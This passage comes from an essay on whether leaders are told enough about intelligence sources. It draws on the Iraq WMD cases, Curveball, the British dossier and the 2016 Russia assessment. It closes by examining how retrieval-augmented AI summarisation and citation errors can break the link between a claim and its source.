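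A reader who sees "multiple sources" will reasonably suppose that several people independently reported the same thing. If most of the claim depends on one person, the phrase hides the most important fact. Secrecy doesn't require that wording, since "mainly one source" would not have exposed anyone.

The analysts who wrote for leaders may have been misled about sources themselves. The WMD Commission found that analysts usually couldn't tell from a series of CIA reports whether one agent was repeating himself or several agents agreed. The reports' descriptions of sources were little help. One report on an alleged sale of uranium to Iraq described its source as "a contact with excellent access who does not have an established reporting record". The source was Joseph Wilson, a former American ambassador whom the CIA had sent to Niger to investigate, but a reader could easily have pictured an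 official in Niger's government.

The daily briefs also used information from a source whom an agency had already identified as a fabricator. The commissioners don't name him in that passage, but he was probably a man they discuss elsewhere, who was connected with an exile group called the Iraqi National Congress. He had told the Defense Intelligence Agency's spying arm, then called the Defense HUMINT Service, that Iraq had mobile laboratories for biological weapons. In May 2002 the service concluded that he was inventing things and issued a fabrication notice, a warning to everyone who received his reports.

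However, it did not withdraw the reports or attach the notice to them electronically. An analyst who found one that autumn had to remember the notice and realise that the report came from the same man, which was not always obvious from the text. His claims appeared again in the national estimate on Iraq's weapons in October 2002 and in Secretary of State Colin Powell's speech to the United Nations in February 2003.

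Powell had asked about the sources, and he and his staff spent several days trying to remove every dubious item from the speech. A Defense HUMINT official who knew about the fabrication notice attended two of the meetings on the draft but said nothing, because he didn't realise that the passage under discussion came from the source the notice was about. Powell also relied on another informant, known as Curveball, and never heard that people inside the CIA doubted him. A leader can therefore ask about sources repeatedly, even with someone in the room who knows that one is unreliable, and still not be told.

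It is harder to say whether Bush asked about the sources in his daily briefs. The order that created the WMD Commission gave it no authority to investigate how leaders used intelligence, so its report contains little about the questions they asked. It does mention that senior readers of the brief often asked the briefer follow-up questions, and that the briefer typically brought back the answer as another article. One official's questions could therefore produce many articles on a subject, which could persuade other readers that the subject was important. The commissioners still wanted more questioning, and urged Bush to accept no important assessment until the agencies had explained exactly how they reached it and what else might be true.

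By 2005 the National Intelligence Council had begun requiring collecting agencies to verify the sources behind its estimates, and had included collectors from the start of drafting. Ten years earlier, Deutch had put the council in charge of his review process.

### Twelve officials who received more

Some leaders get source detail without asking for it. *Iraq's Links to Terrorism*, a chapter of the Senate intelligence committee's 2004 report on prewar intelligence, describes two versions of a CIA paper. The CIA finished the first, *Iraqi Support for Terrorism*, in September 2002. No one had requested it, but agency officials thought new intelligence justified another look. Because the paper identified sensitive sources and methods, the CIA limited its distribution to 12 senior officials.

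The recipients included the secretary of state and his deputy, the attorney general, the treasury secretary, the national security advisor and her deputy, the vice president's chief of staff, and the heads of the FBI and the Secret Service. The CIA left a copy with 11 of the recipients and showed the paper to the transportation secretary without leaving one. The president is not on the list. He may have learned the same things from his national security advisor or his daily brief, but the chapter does not cover that.

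In January 2003 the CIA produced a second version for a wider readership, including Congress. Analysts removed references to the most sensitive sources and methods and added information from recently captured prisoners. The Senate committee found the agency's main papers on the subject highly consistent, so readers of the second version got much the same judgments but were told less about what they were based on. Congress did not see the first version until October 2003, seven months after the invasion.

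The 12 officials are an exception to the premise that leaders see little of the sourcing, though perhaps a modest one, since a paper can identify a source as a tapped phone line or a man in a certain ministry without giving a name. Leaders outside that group are the clearest example of leaders who were not allowed to know. A cabinet secretary left off the list had no right to the paper, and a member of Congress who asked for source detail in January 2003 would have been refused. But the CIA decided who received the detail according to their jobs, and most of the people close to a president did receive it.

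Readers of the President's Daily Brief could get still more information by asking. In October 2001 one of them requested a paper on Iraq's ties to terrorism. The CIA wrote it, gave it only to readers of the brief, and later refused to give the Senate committee a copy. It is not publicly known whether the paper described its sources.

### Leaders who asked

The clearest record of a president questioning a source is a tape from 16 October 1962. That morning, CIA photo analysts showed President Kennedy pictures an American spy plane had taken of a field in Cuba two days earlier. Kennedy asked, "How do you know this is a medium-range ballistic missile?" Arthur Lundahl, who ran the government's photo interpretation centre, replied that they could tell from its length. Kennedy then asked whether the missile was ready to fire, which affected how long he could wait before acting, and a missile specialist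 told him it was not.

Officials can easily tell a leader about a source when it is a photograph. Kennedy had approved the flight himself, the evidence was on an easel in front of him, and telling him how analysts had measured a missile put no agent's life at risk. But leaders have also known about human sources. Margaret Thatcher read reports from Oleg Gordievsky and knew he was a KGB officer secretly working for MI6. In July 1985 MI6 needed her permission to smuggle him out of the Soviet Union, and her private secretary flew to Scotland to get it. Officials had to tell her about the agent because the decision was about him. A leader deciding whether to believe an agent's report has nearly as good a reason to know about the agent, but officials can present that decision without mentioning him.

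A daily brief from August 2001 falls between these cases. Bush had asked his briefers several times that year whether any reported terrorist threats pointed to the United States. According to the 9/11 Commission, the CIA wrote an article for the brief with those questions in mind, and the White House later declassified it. The article attributes a claim about a terrorist cell in New York to "a clandestine source". It also warns that the CIA had not been able to corroborate a foreign service's 1998 report that Osama bin Laden wanted to hijack an American aircraft. The public version blacks out the names of foreign services, so Bush evidently learned where some of the reports came from. He didn't learn how reliable the clandestine source had been. Still, the article was more candid about sources than many of the articles on Iraqi weapons that he read over the next year and a half.

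Other officials tried to bypass the analysts. The Pentagon's policy office was unhappy with what the agencies were writing about links between terrorist groups, so it assigned two naval reserve officers and an analyst on loan from the Defense Intelligence Agency to read raw reports as well as finished assessments. According to *Iraq's Links to Terrorism*, the analyst said officials should read a June 2002 CIA paper "for content only" and ignore the agency's interpretation.

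The Pentagon group briefed Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld in August 2002, and in September it briefed the deputy national security advisor and the vice president's chief of staff. Its slides listed an April 2001 meeting in Prague between an Iraqi intelligence officer and Mohamed Atta, who led the September 11 hijackers, as a known contact between Iraq and al-Qaida. The 9/11 Commission later concluded that the evidence did not support the report of that meeting. Rumsfeld's deputy, Paul Wolfowitz, praised the briefing and wanted the Pentagon and the CIA to "scrub one another's arguments". CIA Director George Tenet said he "didn't think much of" the briefing, but he delayed a CIA paper so that analysts could meet the Pentagon group. Those who described the analysts' meeting with the group to the Senate committee called it a frank exchange.

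These officials saw more of the underlying reporting than most leaders do. This made them more confident in a weak claim about Prague, because they had the report and had set aside the judgment of the people whose job was to weigh it. Although they saw more, they were less skeptical, at least of the reports they liked, which is contrary to what the continuity argument would suggest.

### The dispute of 2017

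In February 2017 the Wall Street Journal reported that intelligence officials had withheld sensitive information from President Trump for fear that he or his staff would leak it. Current and former officials told the newspaper that in some cases the agencies had withheld the sources and methods behind a report. They said they knew of no case in which anyone had left out crucial information about a threat.

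ODNI denied that the agencies were withholding information from the president, and Mike Pompeo, then CIA director, said that the agency "does not, has not, and will never hide intelligence from the president". Pompeo's statement could be true even if the CIA didn't tell the president who or what its sources were, as long as it gave him everything they reported. According to the newspaper, officials had sometimes kept sources from earlier presidents because they thought a president needed only what the source had revealed and what the agencies made of it. It alleged that officials' distrust of the president was new.

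Three months later H. R. McMaster, the national security advisor, confirmed part of this on the record. The Washington Post had reported that Trump told Russia's foreign minister about an Islamic State plot that the United States had learned of from a foreign partner. McMaster defended Trump by telling reporters that the president "wasn't briefed on the source or method". He had a motive to say so, since a president who didn't know the source could hardly have meant to expose it. But if his account is true, a president could receive intelligence sensitive enough to cause an international row without hearing where it came from. A leader who doesn't know the source also can't judge which details would reveal it.

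If the Wall Street Journal was right, officials deliberately did not tell Trump about sources, whereas if McMaster was right, nobody thought he needed to know. Neither account mentions whether he asked.

### What a handful of failures can prove

These cases show that a president can go years without a warning he should have had. Warnings can be lost in the division that runs the agent, in an agency that fails to recall a report, or in the office of an official who wants to buy an aircraft. The cases are poor evidence of how often this happens.

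These cases became public because something else had gone badly wrong. Investigators examined the double agents' reports because the FBI had caught Ames, and the Iraq articles because troops had searched the country and found no stockpiles. The 95 unmarked reports were about a tenth of those the CIA's team reviewed, but the team was reviewing them because Ames had put the agency's Soviet reporting in doubt, so we can't infer that a tenth of all reports mislead their readers. The WMD Commission acknowledged that it saw only "a limited cross-section" of the daily briefs, all on one subject that the agencies had got wrong.

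The bias could make past practice look either worse or better than it was. No commission investigates a briefing in which the descriptor was accurate and the briefer answered the president's question, so good practice goes unrecorded. Misleading descriptors also go unrecorded when the judgment happens to be right. Without Ames's arrest, the presidents' three reports might still be in a safe, and nobody outside the CIA would know that anything was missing from them.

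Declassified documents don't settle how much leaders have been told about sources. In 2015 and 2016 the CIA released about 5,000 daily briefs from the Kennedy, Johnson, Nixon and Ford administrations, but its reviewers blacked out many passages to protect sources. Historians therefore can't count how often those presidents read a proper account of a source, because such accounts are among the passages most likely to be missing. There is even less record of the questions presidents asked aloud. Kennedy's exchange about the missile survives because he was secretly recording the meeting, and few presidents since Nixon have wanted to keep such tapes.

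## What it means to answer for a source, and when analysts could not

In most of the cases above, somebody knew what was wrong with a source but the leader was never told. CIA officers, for example, suspected that Moscow controlled some of their agents and passed on the agents' reports without a warning. Such cases are consistent with the removal argument, because an expert who stays silent could still have spoken. A case in which a leader asks a willing analyst and learns nothing, because secrecy has hidden the source from the analyst too, is harder to reconcile with the argument's second premise, that the people leaders question know the source or can reach someone who does. Testing that premise requires a clearer idea of what a person must be able to do to answer for a source.

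### Five abilities

Someone who answers for a source must be able to:

1. trace the claim to the report it came from, and tell whether two reports that agree have one origin or two;
2. judge the source's access, record and motives well enough to say how far to trust it on this subject;
3. admit what is unknown, which takes a fair idea of where the evidence stops;
4. go back to the collector with a new question and get a reply;
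5. bear the consequences of a wrong answer, such as lost standing or a lost job.

Bearing the consequences is more a position than a skill, but it gives people a reason to take care over the rest.

Suppose the president asks about the tank trains, and the analyst calls the reports officer, then answers: "One man told us, and he was repeating a colleague. He has done that twice before and was wrong both times. We don't know whether the colleague saw the order. We can ask him by tomorrow, and I would wait." The analyst has traced the claim, judged the source, admitted a gap and offered to find out more. If the tanks cross the border tonight, the analyst will take the blame for advising the president to wait.

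These abilities often belong to different people. An analyst may be able to trace a claim to a numbered report but know nothing about the man who supplied the information. The case officer who has been meeting him for years may not know that a warning of war depends on him.

Answering for a source differs from transparency, in which the reader sees the source, and from explanation, in which the reader sees the reasoning. The Pentagon officials who read raw reports about a meeting in Prague had transparency, and it made them more confident in a weak claim. An explanation, whether from a person or a machine, can be reasonable even if the evidence behind it is false. "Wagons are gathering, officers have lost their leave and a source reports tank trains, so an attack is likely" would look just as reasonable if the scheduler had made up the trains. Somebody has to check on the scheduler to find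 that out.

### Depending on someone else's evidence

Philosophers use "testimony" to mean what people believe because others tell them, and they have argued about when it is reasonable to trust it. In "Epistemic Dependence" (1985), John Hardwig argued that a person can have good reason to believe something without having any of the evidence for it, if they have good reason to think someone else has that evidence. His example was a physics paper with 99 authors. No single author could have done the whole experiment, and many could not have said how their colleagues arrived at a given number. Hardwig thought people who insisted on checking everything themselves would end up with crude and badly informed beliefs.

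If Hardwig is right, the continuity argument is based on the wrong test for leaders. A president can rely on an analyst without seeing the evidence about the trains, but needs grounds for thinking that the analyst has it, or that the analyst has grounds for trusting the reports officer, and so on down to somebody who has dealt with the source. That condition is still demanding. Even if everyone in the chain trusts the next person, the president's trust is unfounded if the last one has never dealt with the source. In "The Role of Trust in Knowledge" (1991), Hardwig added that such trust depends on the other person's honesty and care as well as their competence.

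In "Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?" (2001), Alvin Goldman listed what a novice can go on when experts disagree: the arguments each expert makes, whether other experts agree, what people who assess experts think of them, their interests and biases, and their past record, which he thought might be the best guide. He also warned that agreement among many experts adds little if they are all repeating one of them. Analysts have this problem with agents' reports, as leaders do with agencies.

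In "Asserting" (1983), Robert Brandom argues that a person who asserts something allows others to repeat it and takes on the job of defending it, so anyone who repeats it can refer a challenge back to that person. An intelligence chain works like this until a question reaches a restricted compartment, or a foreign service that won't let anyone talk to its informant.

### What analysts of Iraq could not find out

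The Senate intelligence committee concluded in 2004 that before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, many American analysts could not properly judge the human sources they relied on. The committee had examined the raw reports behind the agencies' main assessments. In Conclusion 9 of its report, it blamed source protection policies that told or encouraged reports officers to leave out relevant detail about their sources. Analysts had only "nonspecific source lines" and almost never learned how the collectors had obtained the information.

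The committee reached Conclusion 9 while studying reports on Iraq's links with al-Qaida, for which only CIA analysts had received details of the sources. It conceded that the final analysis had so far proved accurate, but worried that the agencies would miss a warning another time. Vague descriptors don't always produce wrong judgments, but they make it hard for anyone outside the CIA to notice when a judgment is wrong.

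In the harsher Conclusion 81, the committee found that the CIA "continues to excessively compartment" reports from human sources, and that it had failed to share important information about those sources with analysts who had a need to know. In one instance, the CIA told other agencies that Iraq was trying to obtain mapping software that covered only the United States. Many analysts thought this suggested that Iraq might be planning to attack the United States with small drones. The CIA had further information about the purchase that the committee thought essential to judging Iraq's intentions, but did not share it until well after the national estimate of October 2002 had gone out.

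When the committee asked for the most sensitive reports, officials supplied a number of them but could not be sure they had found them all, because it was difficult to search across compartments. If the agencies couldn't be sure of finding every report for a Senate inquiry after the war, an analyst with a week to write a paper before the war had little chance of doing so. Such an analyst can honestly tell a leader that no report contradicting the assessment has turned up in the places the analyst is allowed to look, but not that none exists.

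Some analysts did go back to the collectors. In February 2002 the CIA's spying arm issued a second report from a foreign service about a supposed deal for Iraq to buy uranium from Niger. A State Department analyst who doubted the story asked whether the source could take a lie-detector test. A CIA analyst also asked about the source and, by the analyst's own account, heard from the spying arm that it was "very credible". The answer included none of the facts behind that judgment, so the analyst could do little except repeat it. The documents behind the story were forgeries. One of them mentioned a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a 'Curveball'*.

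Analysts sometimes failed to explain what a claim rested on even when secrecy didn't prevent them. The October 2002 estimate put Iraq's stocks of chemical agent at up to 500 metric tons, much of it made in the previous year. The Senate committee found that this judgment rested largely on an earlier one, that Iraq might have been moving chemical weapons that spring. The earlier judgment rested largely on another, that the presence of a particular tanker truck was a possible sign of chemical or biological weapons activity. At each step, analysts had left out the doubts attached to the step before. They could have traced the claim through their own agencies' judgments but didn't, or at least didn't tell their readers.

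### Curveball and Colin Powell's speech

Curveball was an Iraqi chemical engineer who sought asylum in Germany and made up a claim that Iraq was producing biological weapons in trucks. *Case Study*, the WMD Commission's chapter on Iraq, follows the claim from his first debriefings to Powell's speech at the United Nations and shows in unusual detail who could have answered for him.

The German service refused to let the Americans question him, saying he would not speak to them. It sent accounts of its interviews to the Pentagon's Defense HUMINT Service, which turned them into almost 100 reports between January 2000 and September 2001. Officials there considered themselves a "conduit". They thought analysts were responsible for validating a source, which analysts did by finding his information credible.

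The CIA's weapons analysts did check his information against satellite images and earlier reports, and found it detailed and technically plausible. The commission pointed out that analysts can only test whether a story is consistent and possible. A well-informed liar will pass that test, so collectors have to establish whether the man was ever in a position to know what he reported. The collectors had left the checking to the analysts, who could not establish that.

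There were plenty of warnings:

- In May 2000 a Defense Department official working with the CIA met Curveball for a medical check. He seemed to have a hangover, and he spoke excellent English, although the Germans had said he spoke none.
- In early 2001 the Germans reported that he was "out of control" and that they couldn't find him.
- In April 2002 a second foreign service told the CIA that it was inclined to believe much of his reporting, but that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators.
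- Satellite images showed a wall across the path that he said the trucks used.

The CIA's weapons analysts knew about all of these warnings and went on believing Curveball. They speculated that Iraq had put up the wall temporarily to fool the satellites. Analysts at other agencies, who might have taken the warnings more seriously, did not receive the CIA's internal messages about his behaviour. The October 2002 estimate then attributed the claim about the trucks to multiple sources, though the two others still thought sound had supplied one report each. It also described Curveball as "credible". The word apparently meant only that what he described was technically possible, but few leaders would have read it that way.

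Knowledge of Curveball was also badly divided within the CIA. In the autumn of 2002 the chief of the CIA division that dealt with the German service had lunch with one of its representatives, who told him that Curveball was "crazy", had suffered a breakdown and might be a fabricator. The representative added that his service would deny all this if anyone asked officially. The division chief says he passed the warning on but thought it "no big deal", because he assumed that the agencies had plenty of other evidence. He knew more about the source than most of his colleagues, but he couldn't see which evidence the assessment relied on. Officials also need to be able to trace a source to the judgments that depend on it.

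On 19 December an aide to the CIA's deputy director, John McLaughlin, called a meeting to settle what the agency thought of Curveball. The situation was very close to the one Goldman describes. An officer from the division argued that nobody had vetted the man. She pointed out that his information had improved while he needed help with resettlement and declined once he had it. She said the supposed corroboration showed only that he had visited certain places. A weapons analyst replied that his reports were detailed, technically accurate and backed by another source. The aide sided with the analyst, whom he regarded as the "master of the case".

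The aide relied on the analyst's arguments and standing, which Goldman includes among the things a novice can use. But the analyst was an expert on biological weapons and the officer was an expert on informants, and whether Curveball was lying was more a question about informants. The officer recalls that when she took her doubts to James Pavitt, who ran the CIA's spying arm, he told her that she wasn't qualified to judge Curveball and that analysts should do it. Pavitt doesn't remember the meeting, but he told the commission that he would have agreed that analysts should decide. Two separate intelligence-collecting organisations therefore left it to analysts to judge Curveball's honesty, although the analysts had no access to him.

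On 27 January 2003, while Powell was preparing his speech, the CIA's office in the relevant country warned that nobody had been able to verify Curveball's information, and that using it on such an important subject needed "the most serious consideration". Soon afterwards the division chief emailed McLaughlin's aide that the Germans "cannot vouch for the validity of the information". The division chief says he also told McLaughlin in person that Curveball might be a fabricator. He says he mentioned problems with the German reports to George Tenet, the CIA's director, by phone the night before the speech. McLaughlin doesn't remember the conversation with the division chief, and Tenet says he and the division chief never discussed Curveball.

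McLaughlin does remember asking the weapons analyst about Curveball that winter and receiving strong assurances. She knew the subject best, and her answer was sincere but wrong. The commission noticed that criticism of Curveball became milder when officers wrote it down and as it went up the hierarchy, so the people Powell relied on were working from softened versions of what the division knew. It found no evidence that the CIA's leaders passed any of the criticism to Powell.

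The consequences didn't fall as they should have, either. By the end of October 2003, CIA analysts investigating in Iraq had reported that Curveball's information was false. Managers were slow to accept this, partly because of how it would look to their superiors. According to the Los Angeles Times, one analyst who argued that Curveball had lied was "read the riot act" and forced to leave the office. Tenet, McLaughlin and Pavitt all left the agency in 2004, but the analyst had been punished for trying to correct the mistake.

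The CIA finally questioned Curveball in March 2004, when he could not explain the wall, and it withdrew his reports that May. According to the commission's *Case Study*, the agencies still had no electronic way in 2005 to tell which papers and briefings had relied on which sources. They couldn't easily work out which leaders had read something that needed correcting.

### The British source "on trial"

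In Britain, a minister could have learned of a new intelligence report that the government's experts on the subject had never seen. In September 2002 the government was about to publish a dossier on Iraq's weapons. On 11 September Richard Dearlove, the chief of MI6, telephoned John Scarlett, who chaired the Joint Intelligence Committee, the body responsible for Britain's intelligence assessments. According to notes reproduced in the Iraq Inquiry (2016), Dearlove described a new source with "phenomenal access" who might be the key to Iraq's chemical and biological programmes. Scarlett asked whether the source definitely had the access, and Dearlove said yes.

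MI6 issued the report the same day. According to the source, Iraq had speeded up production of chemical and biological agents and built more facilities. To protect the source, MI6 sent the report only to named senior officials. MI6 did not make clear to them that it had no direct contact with the source, so they could not have known that the information had passed through somebody else.

Dearlove then briefed Tony Blair, the prime minister, in person. He said the case was still developing and "unproven", as the BBC's *Chilcot report* (2016) records. But John Chilcot, who led the inquiry, thought Dearlove's personal and urgent intervention gave the source's report extra weight before anyone had evaluated it properly. Blair heard about the new source from the head of the service that had found it, which is more than most leaders get, and this probably made him less cautious.

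The specialists who did not see the report worked for Brian Jones, who ran the branch of the Defence Intelligence Staff (DIS) that studied nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The Iraq Inquiry notes that MI6 wanted as few people as possible to know the source existed, though its own technical experts had taken a preliminary look. Two people in the DIS objected that the draft dossier was more definite about Iraq's current production of chemical and biological weapons than the intelligence they had seen could support. Their superiors, who had read the new report, thought it justified the wording.

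The Iraq Inquiry's *Iraq WMD assessments, July to September 2002* reprints the findings of Lord Butler's 2004 review. Butler found that withholding the report from the experts had made the dossier's assessment of chemical weapons production stronger than the intelligence justified, and had deprived MI6 of people who could have helped it judge its own source. He accepted that a new source needed protection, but saw no insuperable obstacle to showing the report to a few experts. The BBC states that no information from this source went into the dossier. That is compatible with Butler's finding, because the report still gave senior officials a reason to overrule their staff.

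If Blair had doubted the report and asked for the government's best chemical weapons analyst, Jones could have told him a lot about chemical weapons but nothing about the report. Dearlove could have told him about it, but his service had never spoken to the man the report supposedly came from. An early draft of the dossier's foreword had Blair say that he and other ministers had been "briefed in detail on the sources". In the published version, he made the safer claim that they had been briefed in detail on "the intelligence".

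After the war, MI6 interviewed the man who had supposedly supplied the information, and he denied supplying it. In July 2003, MI6 withdrew the report and a second one from the same source, as the Iraq Inquiry recounts. Dearlove told a parliamentary committee about the withdrawal that month, according to a letter from his office, but the committee's report, published in September, did not mention it. Jack Straw, the foreign secretary, learned of the withdrawal that September, and only because MI6 needed his permission to show the reports to the committee.

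When Blair gave evidence about the dossier to a public inquiry on 28 August 2003, he did not know that MI6 had withdrawn the reports. He and Geoff Hoon, the defence secretary, found out the following year as a result of the Butler Review, according to the Iraq Inquiry's *Iraq WMD assessments, October 2002 to March 2003*. Blair's spokesman said that MI6 had still been checking the intelligence when Blair testified. That may be so, but MI6 had already decided that the reports were too doubtful to keep in circulation. It had told Blair about the source within a day or so of issuing the report, but took about a year to tell him that the report was unreliable.

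MI6 also checked the source of the dossier's most famous claim too late. The claim, that Iraq could use some chemical or biological weapons within 45 minutes of an order, had come through an intermediary. The Iraq Inquiry recounts that MI6 first met the man behind the claim in 2004, more than a year after the invasion, and that what it learned cast doubt on his reliability.

Scarlett told the Iraq Inquiry that since the Butler Review, the front page of every assessment by Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee has included a box on the strengths and weaknesses of the intelligence. Such a box would have been useful in September 2002 only if its author had known that MI6 wasn't in contact with the source.

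### The assessment of Russian election interference

In December 2016 President Obama asked American intelligence agencies for a full account of Russia's interference in that year's presidential election. One of their judgments, that Vladimir Putin had "aspired" to help Donald Trump win, has been in dispute ever since. The CIA's *Tradecraft Review of the 2016 Intelligence Community Assessment on Russian Election Interference*, dated June 2025, describes how the agencies reached that judgment.

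The review comes out of a political quarrel. Trump had contested the judgment for years, and John Ratcliffe, his appointee as CIA director, ordered the review a few months into Trump's second term. The CIA did not coordinate the text with other agencies, and parts of it are about whether the Obama White House had political reasons for rushing the assessment. In 2020 the Senate intelligence committee, under a Republican chairman, had defended the same assessment. It found the case for Russian interference coherent and well constructed, and regarded the agencies' disagreement over confidence levels as reasonable and openly argued. Analysts told the committee they had faced no political pressure. In 2018, Republicans on the House intelligence committee had been much more critical of the judgment about Putin's aims.

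According to the review, the judgment that Putin wanted Trump to win depended heavily on one very secret CIA report. The CIA had collected the information in July 2016, and its director, John Brennan, had tightly restricted access to it. The drafters knew about it because they belonged to the "Fusion Cell" (unrelated to AI fusion), a small group that Brennan had set up. Most of the other analysts who contributed to the assessment or reviewed it learned of the report only on 19 December, at the only meeting held to go through the draft line by line. The draft went into formal review the next day.

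More than 200 officials later received the most secret version of the assessment, according to a 2017 ODNI report cited in the review. Given how many people read about the intelligence report afterwards, the CIA's reviewers reasonably asked whether restricting it so severely while analysts were writing had made sense. The Defense Intelligence Agency and the State Department's intelligence bureau took no part in the assessment.

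The Washington Post reported in 2017 that the CIA had sent Obama and three aides an envelope in early August 2016 containing a report from deep inside the Russian government about Putin's role. If this was the same information, Obama had it more than four months before most of the analysts who were supposed to assess it.

A senior CIA operations officer said of one clause in the key report, "We don't know what was meant by that", and added that "five people read it five ways". Even someone on the collecting side could not say definitely what the clause meant, because the uncertainty was in what the source had said. The reviewers went back to the raw intelligence and decided that the drafters' reading fitted it best. They also thought the drafters should have been clearer about how the source got the information on Putin's intentions.

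Late access seems to have affected the debate more than the conclusion. The National Security Agency's analysts pointed to the small number of sources and the possibility of another explanation, and the agency settled on "moderate" confidence while the CIA and FBI chose "high". The reviewers thought "moderate" was right. They also found that the drafters had left out some credible reports suggesting that Putin cared less about who won, but they called the assessment as a whole defensible and much of its workmanship robust. If a leader had asked one of the contributors on 20 December about the key report, the contributor would probably have known about it for only a day.

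### When analysts and collectors came together

The best evidence for the removal argument from this period is a series of visits by Vice President Dick Cheney to the CIA. The agency's head of analysis told the Senate committee that Cheney came about five to eight times between September 2001 and February 2003. Usually a group of analysts and their counterparts among the collectors briefed him on a subject, and then he asked questions. An analyst could tell him where a claim came from, and he could ask a collector about the source and see whether the two agreed.

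Some people thought the visits were meant to push analysts towards the conclusions the White House wanted. A team led by Richard Kerr, a former deputy director of the CIA, heard informal complaints that officials' repeated questions were a form of pressure, but concluded that no one had changed a judgment because of the questions. None of the analysts the Senate committee asked said that anyone had pressed them to alter their assessments of Iraq's weapons. Those who had met Cheney described him as gathering facts. The analysts may have been guarded, because they were speaking to a committee led by Cheney's party while he was in office.

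The committee also judged that officials' repeated questions about Iraq and al-Qaida had improved the CIA's papers on the subject. Some analysts said the questions had made them reread the reports and notice things they had missed. This fits the removal argument's claim that leaders can question sources through people.

Even so, a CIA collector on these visits could speak for the CIA's own agents but not for a man to whom the Germans were restricting access. There is no public sign that the meetings exposed the weakness of the evidence about mobile laboratories.

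In February 2002 Cheney read a Defense Intelligence Agency paper on the supposed uranium deal and asked his briefer what the CIA thought. This question, his best known, helped prompt the CIA to send Joseph Wilson to Niger. Wilson reported back to the CIA, but nobody briefed Cheney on what he had found, and the committee concluded that the CIA should have done so.

### Why experts often see less than leaders

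In the British case and the American case of 2016, secrecy kept experts out more effectively than it kept leaders out. This is predictable, because an agency protecting a source has to keep the list of readers short but can hardly leave off the prime minister or the president's closest advisers. It can easily exclude a specialist in nerve agents, whose need to know may be just as strong but who has no power to insist. Officials get access largely because of their rank, which has little to do with their ability to judge a report.

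This is a problem for both arguments. In the continuity argument, secrecy separates leaders from sources, but Blair knew about the new source. He lacked an expert who had read the report and could tell him what was wrong with it, and he had no reason to suspect that the experts had been left out. The removal argument depends on leaders being able to find such a person. In practice, they could usually reach people with two or three of the five abilities, and the missing ones tended to be judging the source and going back.

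Showing analysts more about a source does not ensure that they will judge it better. The CIA's weapons analysts had more information about Curveball's behaviour than anyone at other agencies, but they explained it away because his story fitted what they already believed. An outsider with the same messages and less attachment to the story might have done better. Butler's narrower advice seems about right. He said that agencies should always look for a way to show a technical report to the best available experts, however sensitive its source.

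A leader can't easily tell which abilities an adviser has. When Dearlove told Scarlett, the Cabinet's most senior intelligence adviser, that the source definitely had access, he sounded like someone in a position to know, and Scarlett accepted it. Scarlett had asked about the source, but if he had asked whether MI6 had ever spoken to the source, Dearlove would have had to say no.

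## Sources withheld by rule and sources lost in machine fusion

Dearlove could have answered that question because MI6 knew how it had obtained the report. Secrecy kept the source's history from Scarlett and Blair but did not destroy it. The continuity argument's third premise is that AI fusion hides from leaders only what secrecy already hid from them. That may be true of the page the leader reads, since it never mentioned the scheduler's lunch in the first place. But fusion could also mislay or destroy information behind the page that secrecy had only withheld, and then there might be nobody who could answer a leader's question about the source.

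### A sealed file, a shredded file and a file without a label

Suppose the president asks what supports the warning about the tanks, and the answer is in one file. If the file is sealed in a safe, the president can order the officer who has the key to hand it over or, more safely for the scheduler, to read it and say how far to trust him. If someone has shredded the file, no order can bring it back. Or the file may be intact but unlabeled, on a shelf with ten thousand others. A clerk who read them all would eventually find it, but perhaps not within the two weeks the president has.

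The president's page is identical in all three situations, so comparing pages, as the continuity argument does, can't distinguish them. Someone knows a source withheld by rule and can be ordered to reveal it, but nobody may be able to recover a source lost in processing, even if every report is still in the archive. A wrong label can do more harm than a missing one, because the clerk brings back the wrong file and everyone stops looking.

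People lose track of sources too. Case officers die, and an analyst who read forty reports last month may not remember which one was persuasive. In 2002 the Defense Intelligence Agency warned that an Iraqi informant was a fabricator but never attached the warning to his reports. The third premise therefore holds unless machines lose links to sources that people would have kept.

### From many reports to one draft

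Most systems that draft from documents use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up relevant passages and a language model writes from them. The software cuts each report into short passages and stores them with the report's number, date and classification. It converts each passage into a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. When an analyst asks whether the army is preparing to attack, the software converts the question in the same way and retrieves the passages, perhaps twenty, with the most similar numbers. An access check removes any that the analyst isn't cleared to read. The model receives the rest along with the question, writes a summary and puts a citation after each sentence.

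A database links each passage to its report until the passages reach the model, but information can still go missing. If the scheduler's report mentions the trains in one passage and his "indirect access" in another, the search may retrieve the passage about the trains without the warning about his access. Software can prevent this by storing the source descriptor with every passage.

Summarising is riskier, as Hirsch, Wan and colleagues found in *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026). They looked for the origin of errors in three open-source "deep research" systems, which search the web and write long reports with citations. Each system is made up of several models that pass notes to one another. The researchers gave each system 20 tasks and checked up to about 200 sentences from each component against the material that component had received.

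Components that summarised one document at a time did best. In a system called MS-Agent, they made mistakes, which could be unsupported claims or missing citations, in 0.9 per cent of sentences. In Nvidia's AI-Q, the rate was 62 per cent for the component that summarised all the results of a search and 71 per cent for the one that turned those summaries into research notes. A language model did the checking and agreed with human judges on 76 per cent of a sample, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the difference is large. It suggests that AI fusion, which consists of merging documents, is prone to such mistakes.

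Some of the damage is easy to repair. Hirsch and colleagues told the main component to avoid uncited information and gave it raw extracts instead of other components' notes. The share of claims supported by their citations rose by 5 per cent, and the reports were no worse in other respects.

### Whether the citation is right

A language model writes a citation the same way it writes the rest of the sentence, by predicting what should come next. It can therefore answer from what it learned in training and add a citation that is merely plausible, as *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) explains.

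A cited document may not support the claim attached to it. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 130 research questions. The leading companies' models nearly always linked to working pages on the right subject, but the pages supported only 39 to 77 per cent of the claims attached to them. As the limit on searches and other tool calls rose from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79 to 17 per cent for GPT-5.4 and from 80 to 58 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. A fusion system that reads hundreds of reports would be at the high end of that range of tool calls, where fewer claims were supported.

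The test was harsh because the researchers applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, and counted a claim as unsupported if the evidence was uncertain. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes another benchmark, in which citation accuracy was 78 per cent for OpenAI's Deep Research and 94 per cent for Claude with search. Specialised subjects seem to be harder. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) examined 4,649 citations of real biomedical papers by three open models and found that 37 per cent fully supported the claim, 47 per cent supported part of it, and 16 per cent led to the wrong paper.

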